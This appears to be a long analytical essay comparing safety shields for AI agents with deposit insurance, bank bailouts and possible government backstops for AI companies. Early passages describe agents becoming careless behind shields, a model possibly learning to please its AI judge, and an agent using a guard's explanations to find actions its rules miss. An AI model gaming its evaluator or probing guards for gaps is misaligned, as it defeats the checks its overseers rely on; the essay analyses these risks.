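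A shield can also hide a decline in an agent's performance. In *Guardian* (2025), a shielded agent's task performance collapsed halfway through training, but its safety score stayed high because the shield kept blocking dangerous actions. The developer suffers the consequences of such a failure during training and can correct it, but only if they measure something other than accidents.

Direct tests with the shield off remain uncommon. In *CarryOn* (2026), a real robot completed all 20 runs without touching an obstacle when its shield was on, and none of 20 when it was off. The robot had practised in a space without obstacles and had never trained behind the shield, so the result shows the effect of having no experience with obstacles, whatever the reason. The same study tested a robot model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 19,664 demonstrations of safe movement, and violations occurred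 in 52.6% of its episodes. Seeing only safe behaviour evidently didn't teach it enough about danger. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) nevertheless suggests that developers may discard a shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy. The Snake results are a good reason to test the agent without the shield first, because a policy that is optimal behind a shield can be dangerous without it.

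### Language-model agents

Unlike the snakes, a language model has read about duplicate charges before anyone trains it with rewards, so it may check an account without ever having paid twice. But knowing about a danger doesn't guarantee care, as the agent that paid Alex twice showed. A language-model agent can also write almost any message or command, so nobody can list its possible actions and calculate the risk of each.

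The nearest equivalent to shield removal is in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, with an instruction to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. They tested it without the instruction, since users of a freely available model may not include it. Without the instruction in training, the model might answer some difficult requests unsafely every time, leaving no safe answer to reward. The instruction therefore helped the model discover good behaviour, as the shield helped the maze agents find the goal.

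After this training, the model gave fewer unsafe answers even without the instruction, and it kept most of its ability in mathematics. The instruction made bad answers less likely but did not block them, so the model could still give one and receive a low score. In this respect, the instruction is closer to a partly faded shield than to the shield in Snake. The result comes from a single model, and the same AI judge scored its answers in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to give answers that this judge scores highly.

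Guards for language-model agents can explain their decisions. *ShieldAgent* (2025) returns a verdict on each action, a list of the rules the action breaks and a written reason. An agent that receives this explanation can change its plan without retraining, but it could also use the explanation to look for a version of the same action that the rules don't cover. The lesson lasts beyond the current task only if somebody stores it or trains the agent on it. Shperberg and colleagues stored fatal mistakes in a table shared by all their agents, so that once one agent had made a mistake, none could repeat it. Ten agents with a shared table learned the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate tables. However, agents that lose access to such a table may also lose its lessons.

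A guard that a company adds after training, such as a check on purchases before payment, can encourage bad habits in a model only if the provider trains the next version behind it. Suppose the practice server used in training silently discards duplicate payments. An agent that retries without checking whether the first payment went through completes every order faster than a careful one, so training favours it. If that agent later buys from a shop whose server accepts both payments, the user pays twice. The provider could find the habit before release by counting the discarded payments or by running the agent against a practice server that accepts duplicates.

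## Deposit insurance and the behaviour of insured banks

Bankers and depositors know about deposit insurance and can plan around it, whereas an agent trained behind a shield can become careless without knowing that the shield exists. When an insured bank fails, the insurer repays its depositors up to a limit. In the United States, the insurer is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency that charges banks premiums, and the limit is generally $250,000 for each depositor at each bank. Without insurance, depositors bear much of the loss when a bank fails, so they have a reason to watch how much risk its bankers take.

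### Why governments insure deposits

Banks promise to repay depositors on demand, yet they lend most of the money for years. Suppose 100 people have each put $1,000 in a bank. The bank holds $10,000 in cash, and its loans will bring in $95,000 next year but would fetch only $60,000 in a hurried sale. The bank is sound, because it will have $105,000 to meet $100,000 of deposits. But if everyone asks for their money today, it can raise only $70,000. The first 70 people in the queue get everything back and the last 30 get nothing, so a depositor who expects the others to withdraw should withdraw too.

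*Deposit Insurance and Market Discipline* (Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt, 2024) starts from Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's 1983 model of bank runs. Depositors cause a run if they expect one and stay calm otherwise. Insurance prevents the run because even the last person in the queue gets paid. In the model this costs nothing, since no run happens and the government never has to raise the taxes that back its promise.

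But depositors must believe the promise, and no insurer holds enough money to pay everyone. In 2016 the FDIC guaranteed about $7 trillion of deposits with a fund of $75 billion, according to *Stealing Deposits* (Jaremski and Calomiris, 2017). Depositors rely on the government behind the fund. When Denmark limited its deposit insurance, deposits above the new limit fell by half.

The 1983 model also assumes that banks invest only in riskless assets, whereas real banks choose their risks and may be tempted to gamble. Large uninsured depositors can discipline a bank by demanding higher interest or leaving, provided they have reliable information and a reason to watch it. Insurance removes depositors' reason to watch the bank. Most private insurance excludes some losses that the customer could have prevented, but deposit insurance pays regardless of why the bank failed, so an insured depositor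 can choose a bank by its interest rate alone.

### The guarantee as a put option

If a bank has assets of 100 and insured deposits of 95, its owners have a stake of 5. Suppose the bank exchanges its assets for a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 120 or 80. The assets are still worth 100 on average, but the owners' stake is worth 25 if the gamble succeeds, and they lose only their 5 if it fails, because they don't have to make up the shortfall. Their stake is now worth 12.5 on average, a gain of 7.5. The insurer bears the same amount as an average loss, because it pays 15 half the time.

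In 1977 the economist Robert Merton showed how to price such a guarantee. He treated it as a put option, a contract that gives its holder the right to sell something at a fixed price. When a bank fails, the insurer in effect buys the bank's assets for the amount that the bank owes its depositors. If the insurer settles accounts at time T, the guarantee is worth

G = B × N(−d₂) − V × N(−d₁),

where

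d₁ = [ln(V/B) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

Here V is the market value of the assets, B is the present value of the insured deposits, and N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The volatility σ measures how much the value of the assets fluctuates in a year. The formula assumes that this value moves continuously and that σ stays constant, so it is better for comparing banks than for predicting losses.

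With assets of 100 and one year to run, it produces these values:

| Volatility of the assets | Guarantee, with deposits of 95 | Owners' stake, with deposits of 95 | Guarantee, with deposits of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 5.4 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| 15% | 3.7 | 8.7 | 2.0 |

If a bank triples its volatility, the guarantee becomes about nine times as valuable, and the owners keep the whole increase if nobody charges for it. A bank can also raise the guarantee's value by operating with less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurer do. Uninsured depositors would demand enough extra interest to cancel the gain. An insurer could do the same by charging each bank a premium equal to G, but it would have to know σ, which the bank knows better and can change after the insurer has set the price. A flat premium of 0.4 would be fair to the cautious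 bank but would give the risky one a subsidy of 3.3 a year.

The one-year formula leaves out the future profits that owners would lose if their bank failed, which matter when they expect many good years. Evidence is therefore needed to determine whether insured banks take more risk.

### State insurance before the FDIC

Eight US states passed deposit insurance laws between 1907 and 1917, most of them in farming regions with many small banks. Member banks paid into a fund that repaid the depositors of failed members, but the states did not guarantee the fund. National banks, which held federal charters, could not join. Insured and uninsured banks therefore competed for the same customers, sometimes in the same town.

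Calomiris and Jaremski (2016), in *Stealing Deposits*, used this arrangement to isolate the effect of insurance. They collected balance sheets from nearly 11,000 banks for 1900 to 1920, in Kansas, Nebraska, South Dakota and five states without insurance. They compared insured banks with national banks in the same states, then subtracted any difference that had also opened up between state-chartered and national banks elsewhere in the region. The revised article, Calomiris and Jaremski (2019), in *Stealing Deposits*, also concluded that insurance removed market discipline. The working paper gives these estimates:

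| | Insured banks | National banks in the same states | Regional trend among state-chartered banks | Effect of insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | +15.6% | −13.8% | −1.4% | +30.8% |
| Loans | +25.2% | −6.5% | +6.8% | +24.9% |
| Cash as a share of assets | −2.5 points | +4.2 points | −3.2 points | −3.5 points |
| Capital as a share of assets | +1.0 point | +2.1 points | +1.5 points | −2.6 points |

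The last column is the first minus the second and third. Capital at insured banks rose by about a point, but by less than one would expect from the other banks' figures, so it fell only in relative terms.

Insured banks took deposits from national banks, which were becoming more cautious. The average national bank in a state with deposit insurance lost about $23,000 of deposits, while the average insured bank gained about $10,600. Since the region had nearly three state-chartered banks for every national one, the national banks' losses could account for about three quarters of the insured banks' gains. The national banks held more cash and capital, perhaps because lending in the region was becoming riskier and their depositors could still leave.

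The timing also suggests that insurance was the cause. Nebraska and South Dakota both passed insurance laws in 1909, but insurance took effect only after further legislation, in 1911 and 1916 respectively. Their state-chartered banks gained ground on national banks only after those later dates.

Calomiris and Jaremski tested whether depositors had stopped watching their banks by measuring how well a bank's condition predicted its deposit growth over the next two years. A 10-point higher share of loans in assets was associated with about 2% lower deposit growth at uninsured banks and about 1.5% higher growth at insured ones. Uninsured banks that held more foreclosed property also lost deposits, while insured banks did not. Depositors seem to have kept watching capital, though. One extra point of capital was associated with 4.4% more deposit growth at uninsured banks and 3.6% more at insured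 ones. Calomiris and Jaremski play this down, although the relationship was about four-fifths as strong at insured banks as at uninsured ones. It may not reflect vigilance, since a new bank starts with plenty of capital and few deposits and then grows whatever its depositors think.

### Boom and collapse

Insurance had its largest effect when banks had a tempting risk to take. Crop prices almost doubled between 1914 and 1919 because the First World War cut the world supply, and insured banks expanded most in counties that grew the crops whose prices rose most. These local differences explain between a third and two thirds of the effects that Calomiris and Jaremski found. Insurance reduced cash as a share of banks' assets by 3.5 percentage points over the whole period but by only 0.4 points before the war, so someone who studied only the prewar years might have concluded that insured banks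 took little extra risk.

Farm prices collapsed after 1920. All the insurance funds stopped paying during the following decade, and depositors lost money in every state with a fund except Texas. Insurance didn't stop the runs either, because depositors could see that falling prices threatened the funds as well as the banks.

The funds also lost the members they most needed, because a sound bank could escape the rising charges for other banks' failures by taking a national charter. In the insured states, 264 banks did so between 1920 and 1929, or 5.5% of state-chartered banks, compared with 0.7% in neighbouring states. In Oklahoma, about one in five left. The departing banks were large, with roughly twice the average capital, so each departure reduced the fund's income more than the loss of a typical member would have.

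Kansas had let banks choose from the start whether to join its deposit insurance scheme, and at least 35% stayed out. By 1920 uninsured banks held capital of about 17% of assets, compared with 13% for insured banks. Insurance generally affected banks' behaviour less in Kansas than under the compulsory schemes in Nebraska and South Dakota, perhaps because Kansas didn't force strong banks to subsidise weak ones. Insured banks in Kansas later failed much more often than uninsured ones. But weaker banks were more likely to join, so we can't tell from that comparison alone how much of the difference insurance caused.

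Economists still disagree about whether the schemes made banks riskier overall. Felipe Aldunate's *Deposit Insurance, Bank Risk-Taking, and Failures* (2019) studies the same eight states and also finds that insured banks gained deposits, but it finds no overall effect on risk-taking or failure rates. Calomiris and Jaremski had criticised an earlier version for comparing only three pairs of states, one year before and one year after insurance began.

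Aldunate also reports that insured banks' funding costs fell. Calomiris and Jaremski suppose that these banks attracted customers with high interest rates, but they had no data on the rates that individual banks paid. If funding costs fell, many depositors must have moved for safety. The shift in deposits is well established, since it appears in both studies, but it is less certain that reckless banks outbid careful ones.

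### Split deposits and the savings-and-loan crisis

A limit on deposit insurance gives large depositors a reason to watch their bank, unless they can get around the limit. The limit applies separately at each bank, so a company with $5 million can insure all of it by spreading it over 20 banks. A deposit broker does this for a fee. Because every deposit is fully insured, the broker has no reason to prefer careful banks and will usually send the money wherever it earns the most.

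This mattered most in the American savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s. Savings and loan associations had made long-term mortgages at low fixed rates. When interest rates rose, they had to pay depositors more than the mortgages earned, and many became insolvent. In 1980 Congress raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 and began to remove the ceilings on deposit interest. Brokers could now split large sums into insured deposits of $100,000 and place them with any institution willing to pay a high rate. The institutions most willing to do so were often those in the worst condition.

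An insolvent institution has a stronger reason to gamble than a sound one. Suppose its assets have fallen to 90 while its insured deposits are still 95. If it invests safely, its owners get nothing and the insurer loses 5. If it instead swaps its assets for a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 110 or 70, the owners get 15 half the time and the insurer's average loss rises to 12.5. Uninsured depositors would have forced such institutions to close by withdrawing their money, but insured depositors supplied them with new money, some of which went into speculative property.

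The insurer didn't have the money to close every insolvent institution early and pay its depositors, and regulators let many stay open. Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt note that politicians and regulators often prefer such delays, because closing a bank cuts off credit to local borrowers. The insurance fund eventually became insolvent too, and Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut of the FDIC put the cost to taxpayers at about $124 billion. The original losses came from the rise in interest rates, but insurance allowed institutions that had already lost their capital to keep growing.

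US law now restricts brokered deposits at banks that are short of capital. Banks have developed another way of splitting deposits, called reciprocal deposits. A customer deposits $1 million at one bank, which keeps $250,000 and passes the rest to three others through a network. Other banks in the network send back an equal amount of their own customers' money. The first bank still has $1 million of funding, all of it insured.

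Small banks like these arrangements because they help them compete with large banks for corporate and municipal customers. Williams (2026), in *Community banks notch rare victory in housing package*, reported that Congress included a provision on reciprocal deposits in a 2026 housing bill. Ludwig (2026), in *Congress has leveled the deposit playing field for community banks*, welcomed the change and argued that two decades of evidence supported it. Beck (2026), in *FDIC Advances Brokered Deposit Rulemaking For Banks*, reported that the FDIC released a notice of rulemaking in November, a step toward implementing a section of the new law that allows certain institutions to avoid the limits on brokered deposits. Congress has thus made it easier for large depositors to obtain full insurance without raising the insurance limit.

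Splitting a deposit is legal and involves no false claim, and it is a sensible way for a company to protect its payroll. But it increases the amount the insurer could lose and leaves one fewer customer who might ask questions about the bank.

### Insurance in calm years and in crises

Depositors don't always discipline the right banks. They often lack the information to tell an insolvent bank from one that is only short of cash, and Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt point out that even central banks struggle to do so in a crisis. Depositors who run on a sound bank damage it, so the discipline that insurance removes is partly harmful.

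Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt argue that insurance can make banks more vulnerable in good times by encouraging them to take risks, but can prevent contagious runs once a crisis has started. The studies they review are broadly consistent with this. In 2002 Asli Demirguc-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache found that countries with explicit deposit insurance were more likely to have a banking crisis. In 2009 Apanard Angkinand studied 47 crises in 35 countries and found that countries with generous insurance lost less economic output. Insurance could therefore make crises more frequent but less damaging, so its overall effect is unclear.

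Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret, because governments often introduce insurance during a crisis and the same troubles can cause both. Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache tried to deal with this by using the decisions of neighbouring countries to predict whether a country would adopt insurance. Changes within one country offer another kind of evidence:

| Change in protection | Finding |
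|---|---|
| Bolivia introduces insurance | Banks make riskier loans without paying depositors more |
| The US raises its limit from $100,000 to $250,000 in 2008 | The banks most affected put more money into risky commercial property loans |
| A lawsuit ends government guarantees for German savings banks in 2001 | The banks cut off credit to their riskiest borrowers |

The German banks responded quickly when their protection ended. Their managers could change course once they knew that lenders would care about risk.

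In the European Union, by contrast, Reint Gropp and Jukka Vesala found that explicit insurance reduced risk-taking, and suggested that this was because a stated limit on coverage had replaced a broader unstated guarantee. In Argentina, Chile and Mexico, depositors withdrew money from weak banks in the 1980s and 1990s even though they were insured, apparently because they doubted that the insurance would pay out. These withdrawals were a form of market discipline, but they also undermined the calm that insurance should provide.

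Reviewers also disagree about the older evidence. Calomiris and Jaremski cite Lee Alston, Wayne Grove and David Wheelock as showing that the farm slump caused more rural bank failures in states with deposit insurance, while Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt cite the same three economists as finding that insurance did not increase failures. In a separate review, *Deposit Insurance* (2016), Calomiris and Jaremski conclude that insurance has generally been associated with more risk to the banking system, and that the rare exceptions had rules that prevented moral hazard. Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt put more weight on differences in design and institutions. On balance, these studies suggest that insured bankers take more risk when they can, but not that abolishing insurance would make banking systems safer.

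### Silicon Valley Bank and the proposals of 2026

Silicon Valley Bank, the 16th-largest lender in the United States, failed in March 2023 after a two-day run. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were above the insured limit, according to the Newsmax column *Raising FDIC Insurance Cap Would Help Smaller Banks Compete* (2026). Many belonged to technology firms that kept millions of dollars there to pay their staff.

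These depositors had an unusually strong reason to watch the bank, yet they did not stop it from building up the losses. When they did act, they all withdrew their money at once. Either they had not understood the risk or they expected the government to protect them if the bank failed. Any who expected this were right, because the government announced that all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which failed soon afterwards, would get their money back in full. It also offered other banks emergency loans that counted high-quality bonds at face value, even though their market value was lower.

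Other banks, including careful ones, paid to protect the uninsured depositors through a special FDIC charge. The failed bank's shareholders were not protected, so its owners and managers still had something to lose. But large depositors elsewhere learned that the insurance limit might not apply to them in a crisis. Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt expect this to weaken large depositors' interest in monitoring banks for years to come.

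The Newsmax column argues that higher insurance might have saved the bank. CCAGW's *Committee Hearing Should End Calls for Deposit Insurance Increase* quotes French Hill, chair of the House Financial Services Committee, who blames poor risk management and supervisors who failed to fix known problems, and says no level of insurance would have made up for them. Full insurance would probably have prevented the two-day run, but it would not have restored the value of the bonds. The savings and loan associations had similar losses, but their depositors were insured, and many stayed open for years while the eventual bill grew. An insurer that covers more deposits therefore has to be readier to close a bank itself, because fewer depositors will force a closure by withdrawing their money.

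In March 2026 Senators Bill Hagerty and Angela Alsobrooks introduced a bill to raise the deposit insurance limit for accounts that pay no interest, which many businesses use for payroll. Their earlier version would have raised it to $10 million. The new one would give the FDIC six months to choose a limit between $250,000 and $5 million (Mueller, 2026, *Lawmakers introduce revamped bipartisan deposit insurance bill*). On the same day, House Republicans announced three narrower bills: one to create emergency guarantees for such accounts, one to update the limit's adjustment for inflation, and one to study whether to raise the limit (ABA Banking Journal, 2026, *Lawmakers introduce deposit insurance reform bills*).

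Supporters of the Senate bill say that customers already assume the government will rescue the largest banks, so smaller ones need more insurance to compete. In *A “Main Street” Bank Bill That Would Really Hurt Main Street*, Jealous objects that the bill would mainly help big depositors and would cover some banks with more than $100 billion in assets. Banks with less than $10 billion would pay none of the extra cost for ten years. This exemption would help small banks but also give them extra protection for free, the condition under which Merton's formula predicts the greatest reward for risk.

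The price of existing insurance may fall too. *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the FDIC proposed lower premiums in June because its fund was in good health. A full fund shows that the insurer can pay for failures, but in Merton's account the value of the guarantee depends on the banks' assets and capital. Banks could also be building up risk during the quiet period that fills the fund, as Kansas and Nebraska banks did during the war.

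The FDIC limit was still $250,000 in September 2026, when a group of community banks was planning to offer private insurance above it. Wack (2026), in *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?*, reports that sceptics point to the spotty history of such efforts. If banks can choose whether to join, the weakest will have the most to gain, as they did in Kansas. The group could reject weak banks or charge them more, but unlike the FDIC it would have no government backing if several members failed together.

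## Implicit bailout guarantees for large banks and for AI companies

The large depositors at Silicon Valley Bank got back their uninsured money. Lenders to a big company can have the same kind of protection, which economists call an implicit guarantee. Investors expect a government to rescue the company's creditors, although it has not committed to do so. Taxpayers would bear the loss, and the company pays no premium for the guarantee.

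The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest US banks, summarises the effect on borrowing in one formula:

S = p × L × (1 − b).

The credit spread S is the extra interest that a company pays compared with the government. The company defaults with probability p, lenders lose a share L of their money without a rescue, and b is the probability of a rescue. Suppose L is 60%.

| Chance of a rescue | Spread if the risk of default is 1% a year | Spread if it is 2% a year |
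|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60% | 1.20% |
| 50% | 0.30% | 0.60% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 0.12% |

A bank with $100 billion of debt that doubles its risk of default pays an extra $600 million a year in interest if nobody expects a rescue, but only $60 million if lenders think a rescue is 90% likely. The guarantee makes borrowing cheaper and reduces the penalty for taking risks. Researchers look for both effects, but they can't directly observe how likely lenders think a rescue is. A low credit spread could mean that the bank is safe or that lenders expect the government to pay.

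### Share prices and bond prices

In 1984, after the US government rescued the bank Continental Illinois, the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank supervisor, named 11 banks as too big to fail. O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, used an event study, which compares share prices just after a piece of news with the prices expected without it. The covered banks' shares gained value, and other banks' shares lost value. The changes varied with a bank's size and, as Merton's account would predict, with its solvency. Investors were responding to the Wall Street Journal's description of the policy, so the price changes depended on what they believed about the guarantee.

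An event study captures only a change in expectations. To follow expectations over many years, *The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2016) examined unsecured bonds of more than 300 US financial institutions and about 1,000 other companies from 1990 to 2012. It measured each firm's distance to default, which is the gap between its assets and its debts, divided by how much the assets fluctuate. It also calculated how far the spread fell when a firm's distance to default rose by one standard deviation. The results are in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

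| | Mid-sized firms | Largest tenth of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 105 | 21 |
| Non-financial | 56 | 49 |

Ordinary advantages of size, such as having more varied businesses, seem unlikely to explain why large banks borrow more cheaply. Those advantages should also apply outside finance, where size made little difference to how closely lenders followed risk. Credit ratings also suggest that lenders count on outside support for banks. The rating agency Fitch gave each institution one rating that counted possible support and another that ignored it. When Acharya and colleagues used both to predict spreads, only the rating that counted support helped.

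They estimate that the guarantee lowered the largest institutions' borrowing costs by about 30 basis points. That was worth an average of $30 billion a year, and more than $100 billion during the financial crisis. The dollar figures are rough because they assume the same discount on all uninsured debt.

Investors suddenly doubted the guarantee when the government let Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, fail in September 2008. Within days, spreads at the largest institutions had risen by over 100 basis points more than at smaller ones and had become more sensitive to risk. Lenders could evidently start monitoring risk again very quickly. Rescue announcements had the opposite effect to Lehman's failure.

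A bank can make a rescue more likely, though it can't make a false claim on an unwritten promise. One way is to grow. Acharya and colleagues cite María Fabiana Penas and Haluk Unal's finding that bond spreads tend to fall after a merger that makes a bank too big to fail. Another way is to take the same risks as other banks, because a government is more likely to step in when many banks fail together. Investors charged smaller institutions more for exposure to industry-wide trouble but charged the largest ones less.

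### Did the guarantee shrink after 2008?

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was supposed to make creditors pay when a large bank fails. Acharya and colleagues at first found that its passage hardly changed investors' expectations of a bailout. *The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2022), which uses data up to 2020, found that spreads after 2012 were as sensitive to risk at large financial firms as at small ones. The reforms took years to implement, so the later result is the better test of them.

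Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, also found that the implicit guarantee weakened after the crisis. They fitted a model of bank values to the accounts and market prices of six large US banks. Before the crisis, prices implied about a 5% chance that the government would let such a bank's creditors take losses. According to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), that chance rose to about 10% after the crisis and eventually to as much as 20%. For the same risk of insolvency, these banks paid roughly 170% more to borrow in wholesale markets after the crisis than before it. The simple formula gives a similar increase of 160% if the average chance of a rescue falls from 95% to 87%, because lenders' expected losses rise from 5% to 13% of what they would be without any guarantee.

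In *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, Falasconi (2026) separates the effects of bank risk and bailout expectations by checking whether spreads and default probabilities move in the same direction. If banks become riskier, both should rise. If lenders stop expecting a rescue, spreads should rise but default probabilities should fall, because debt becomes more expensive and banks borrow less. After 2010, spreads were 34 basis points higher than before the crisis. Falasconi estimates that lower expectations of a rescue added 28 basis points and weaker banks added 18, while stricter capital rules subtracted 12. Lower expectations of a rescue also account for about half of the three-percentage-point fall in banks' borrowing as a share of their assets.

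Other estimates disagree about how today's guarantee compares with the one before the crisis.

| Source | Before the crisis | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Berndt and colleagues | Rescue about 95% likely | 80% to 90% |
| Falasconi | About 94% likely | 75%, later about 85% |
| *Bank rescues and bailout expectations* | Lower than at the 2008 peak | Back to the earlier level |
| Financial Stability Board | Smaller funding advantage than in the crisis | Down since 2012 but still above the earlier level |

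*Bank rescues and bailout expectations* compared bond spreads with share returns. The last row of the table gives a finding on funding costs from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, as reported by Finadium. One method explained in the Board's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2021) compares the share returns of the most important financial firms with those of similarly large but less important ones. Investors who expect a rescue should accept lower returns. By this measure, the subsidy from expected rescues fell in Europe and the United States after 2012, but not in other regions.

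Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. In the formula, the guarantee reduces the spread by p × L × b. Suppose the risk of default rises from 0.2% to 0.5% a year while the chance of a rescue falls from 95% to 80%. With a loss of 60%, the reduction still grows from about 11 to 24 basis points. Lenders could therefore be less confident of a rescue than before the crisis even though the guarantee saves banks more.

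All these studies rely on market prices, because few large banks have failed since the reforms. The Financial Stability Board acknowledges that its evidence is indirect, and notes in a press release (2021) that banks came through the pandemic with unprecedented public support. In *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, Hellwig (2021) disputes the board's assessment and thinks that banks are still too big to fail. Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, and the Swiss government helped its rival UBS to buy it. The Australian National University points out that this happened after the data of Berndt and colleagues end.

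The banks' trade body cites work by Berndt and colleagues as evidence that the reforms succeeded. The reforms did change investors' expectations, but investors still consider a bailout 87% likely, so most of the implicit guarantee remains.

### OpenAI and the federal backstop

In November 2025, OpenAI was planning to spend more than $1 trillion on computing infrastructure. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company wanted banks, private equity and a federal "backstop" or "guarantee" to help finance its chips, according to the CNBC report in Slashdot's *OpenAI CFO Says Company Isn't Seeking Government Backstop, Clarifying Prior Comment*. She said a guarantee would make the financing cheaper and let the company borrow more on top of its equity (quoted in Dataquest's *Does OpenAI thinks the government need to backstop the future?*). Guaranteed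 banks benefit in the same two ways. SpaceDaily's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) reports that Friar also mentioned the uncertain lifespan of AI data centres, a risk that private lenders would otherwise have to price.

Friar withdrew the suggestion on Wednesday 5 November, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He said the country had at least five major companies building the most advanced models, and that if one failed, others would replace it (Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025)). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres (Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances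 OpenAI from data center bailout talk*). On 7 November, unnamed officials said a backstop was not being considered (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025)).

OpenAI had also sent the White House a letter calling for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to expand the country's industrial base. This need not contradict Altman, because the money could go to factories that make chips or power equipment. A grant lowers a project's cost whether or not the project succeeds, but a guarantee pays only if the project fails, so the guarantee gives the borrower more reason to gamble.

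Friar had described an explicit guarantee, which a government can refuse, but an implicit guarantee doesn't depend on anyone asking for it. On 18 November, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the administration about its plans and suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials would have no choice but to rescue it (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI*, 2025). That would be like a bank merging to become too big to fail. But a company that borrows heavily from many lenders becomes entangled even if it doesn't intend to.

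By June 2026, OpenAI and the Trump administration were discussing a government stake in the company, possibly through a fund that would pay citizens. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reports that they had not agreed on terms and warns that a government with shares to protect would have a direct reason to step in. Blaze Media's *OpenAI wants to make its losses public property* (2026) makes the same objection from the political right.

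On the left, *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) urges Democrats to refuse to bail out the industry if it gets into trouble. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* (Sherer) calls on policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a bailout. A bailout would evidently have opponents in both parties.

### When a rescue is credible

Lenders have good reason to expect a rescue if a company's failure would harm outsiders, no rival could take over in time, and the government has the means and a motive to act. Congress wrote the first condition into US banking law in 1991. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Fixing FDICIA*, the law made uninsured depositors more likely to lose money in a bank failure, but let regulators protect them fully if the failure could seriously damage the industry and the economy.

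An AI company could harm outsiders through its debts. Horowitz's critical column from late 2026, *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, cites International Monetary Fund figures on 14 deals in which technology companies invest in one another, borrow and promise future purchases. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of revenue commitments. Horowitz also reports that the chip maker Nvidia lists guarantees with a maximum exposure of $118 billion. If a large buyer of computing power failed, its suppliers and their lenders might lose money too.

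A dominant provider of AI agents could also harm outsiders by shutting down. Businesses that rely on its agents to pay suppliers or answer customers would have to stop or do the work by hand. Sacks replies that rivals would take over. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, strengthen his case because other companies can keep running them after the developer has gone. Somebody would probably also buy a bankrupt provider's own model and servers if customers were paying more than the service cost to run.

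Switching still takes time, because a business has to connect the new agent to its accounts, rewrite its instructions and test it on its own orders. It could keep a second provider ready, but many businesses won't pay for a spare they may never use. Rivals also can't take over from a failed company if they fail at the same time. Five companies that depend on the same lenders and the same boom in demand might all run out of money together, as banks with similar loans can. Sacks's argument is therefore good against rescuing one provider, but much weaker in an industry-wide slump.

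The US government could rescue an AI company by lending to it, buying its shares or guaranteeing its debts, although a large programme might need a vote in Congress. A public stake in the company or fear of falling behind China would give the government a reason to step in, but political opposition would discourage it.

Market prices suggest that lenders don't expect every AI company to be safe. CoreWeave, a cloud company backed by Nvidia, has about $50 billion of debt. Horowitz cites a Reuters report that insuring this debt against default cost 1,314 basis points a year, or about 13% of the amount insured. If lenders would lose 60% in a default, the formula gives about a 22% chance of default without a rescue each year, though any extra that investors charge for bearing the risk raises this estimate. Lenders can't have had much faith in a guarantee for CoreWeave, but they might still expect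 one for a larger company that more businesses depend on.

Official refusals are weaker evidence than these prices, because a government's interests change once a company is failing. Suppose a failure would cost outsiders $200 billion and a rescue would cost taxpayers $50 billion. Beforehand, the government should rule out a rescue to make lenders careful. Once the company has made its bad investments, a rescue saves a net $150 billion, and lenders can work this out too. In 2008, the US government refused to save Lehman Brothers, then rescued the creditors of AIG, an insurer, the day after Lehman collapsed. In 2023, it covered deposits above a long-standing legal limit. Sacks's refusal would be more credible if officials had a way to keep a failing provider's service running without paying its lenders.

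### Creditors, the service and the users

A state that rescued an AI provider could protect the provider's creditors, keep its service running, or compensate users who lose money through its agents' errors. These measures have different effects on the provider's incentive to fix the errors.

Suppose a provider's agents make duplicate payments that cost users $50 million a year. The provider could prevent them for $20 million. If it does nothing, customers leave and it loses $40 million in profit. If the state compensates users, most of them stay, and the provider loses only $10 million. These invented figures give the following results, in millions of dollars a year.

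| What the state protects | Profit lost without the fix | Charge from the state without the fix | Provider's net gain from the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Creditors | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Continuity of service | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Users' losses, at public expense | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Users' losses, charged to the provider | 10 | 50 | 40 |

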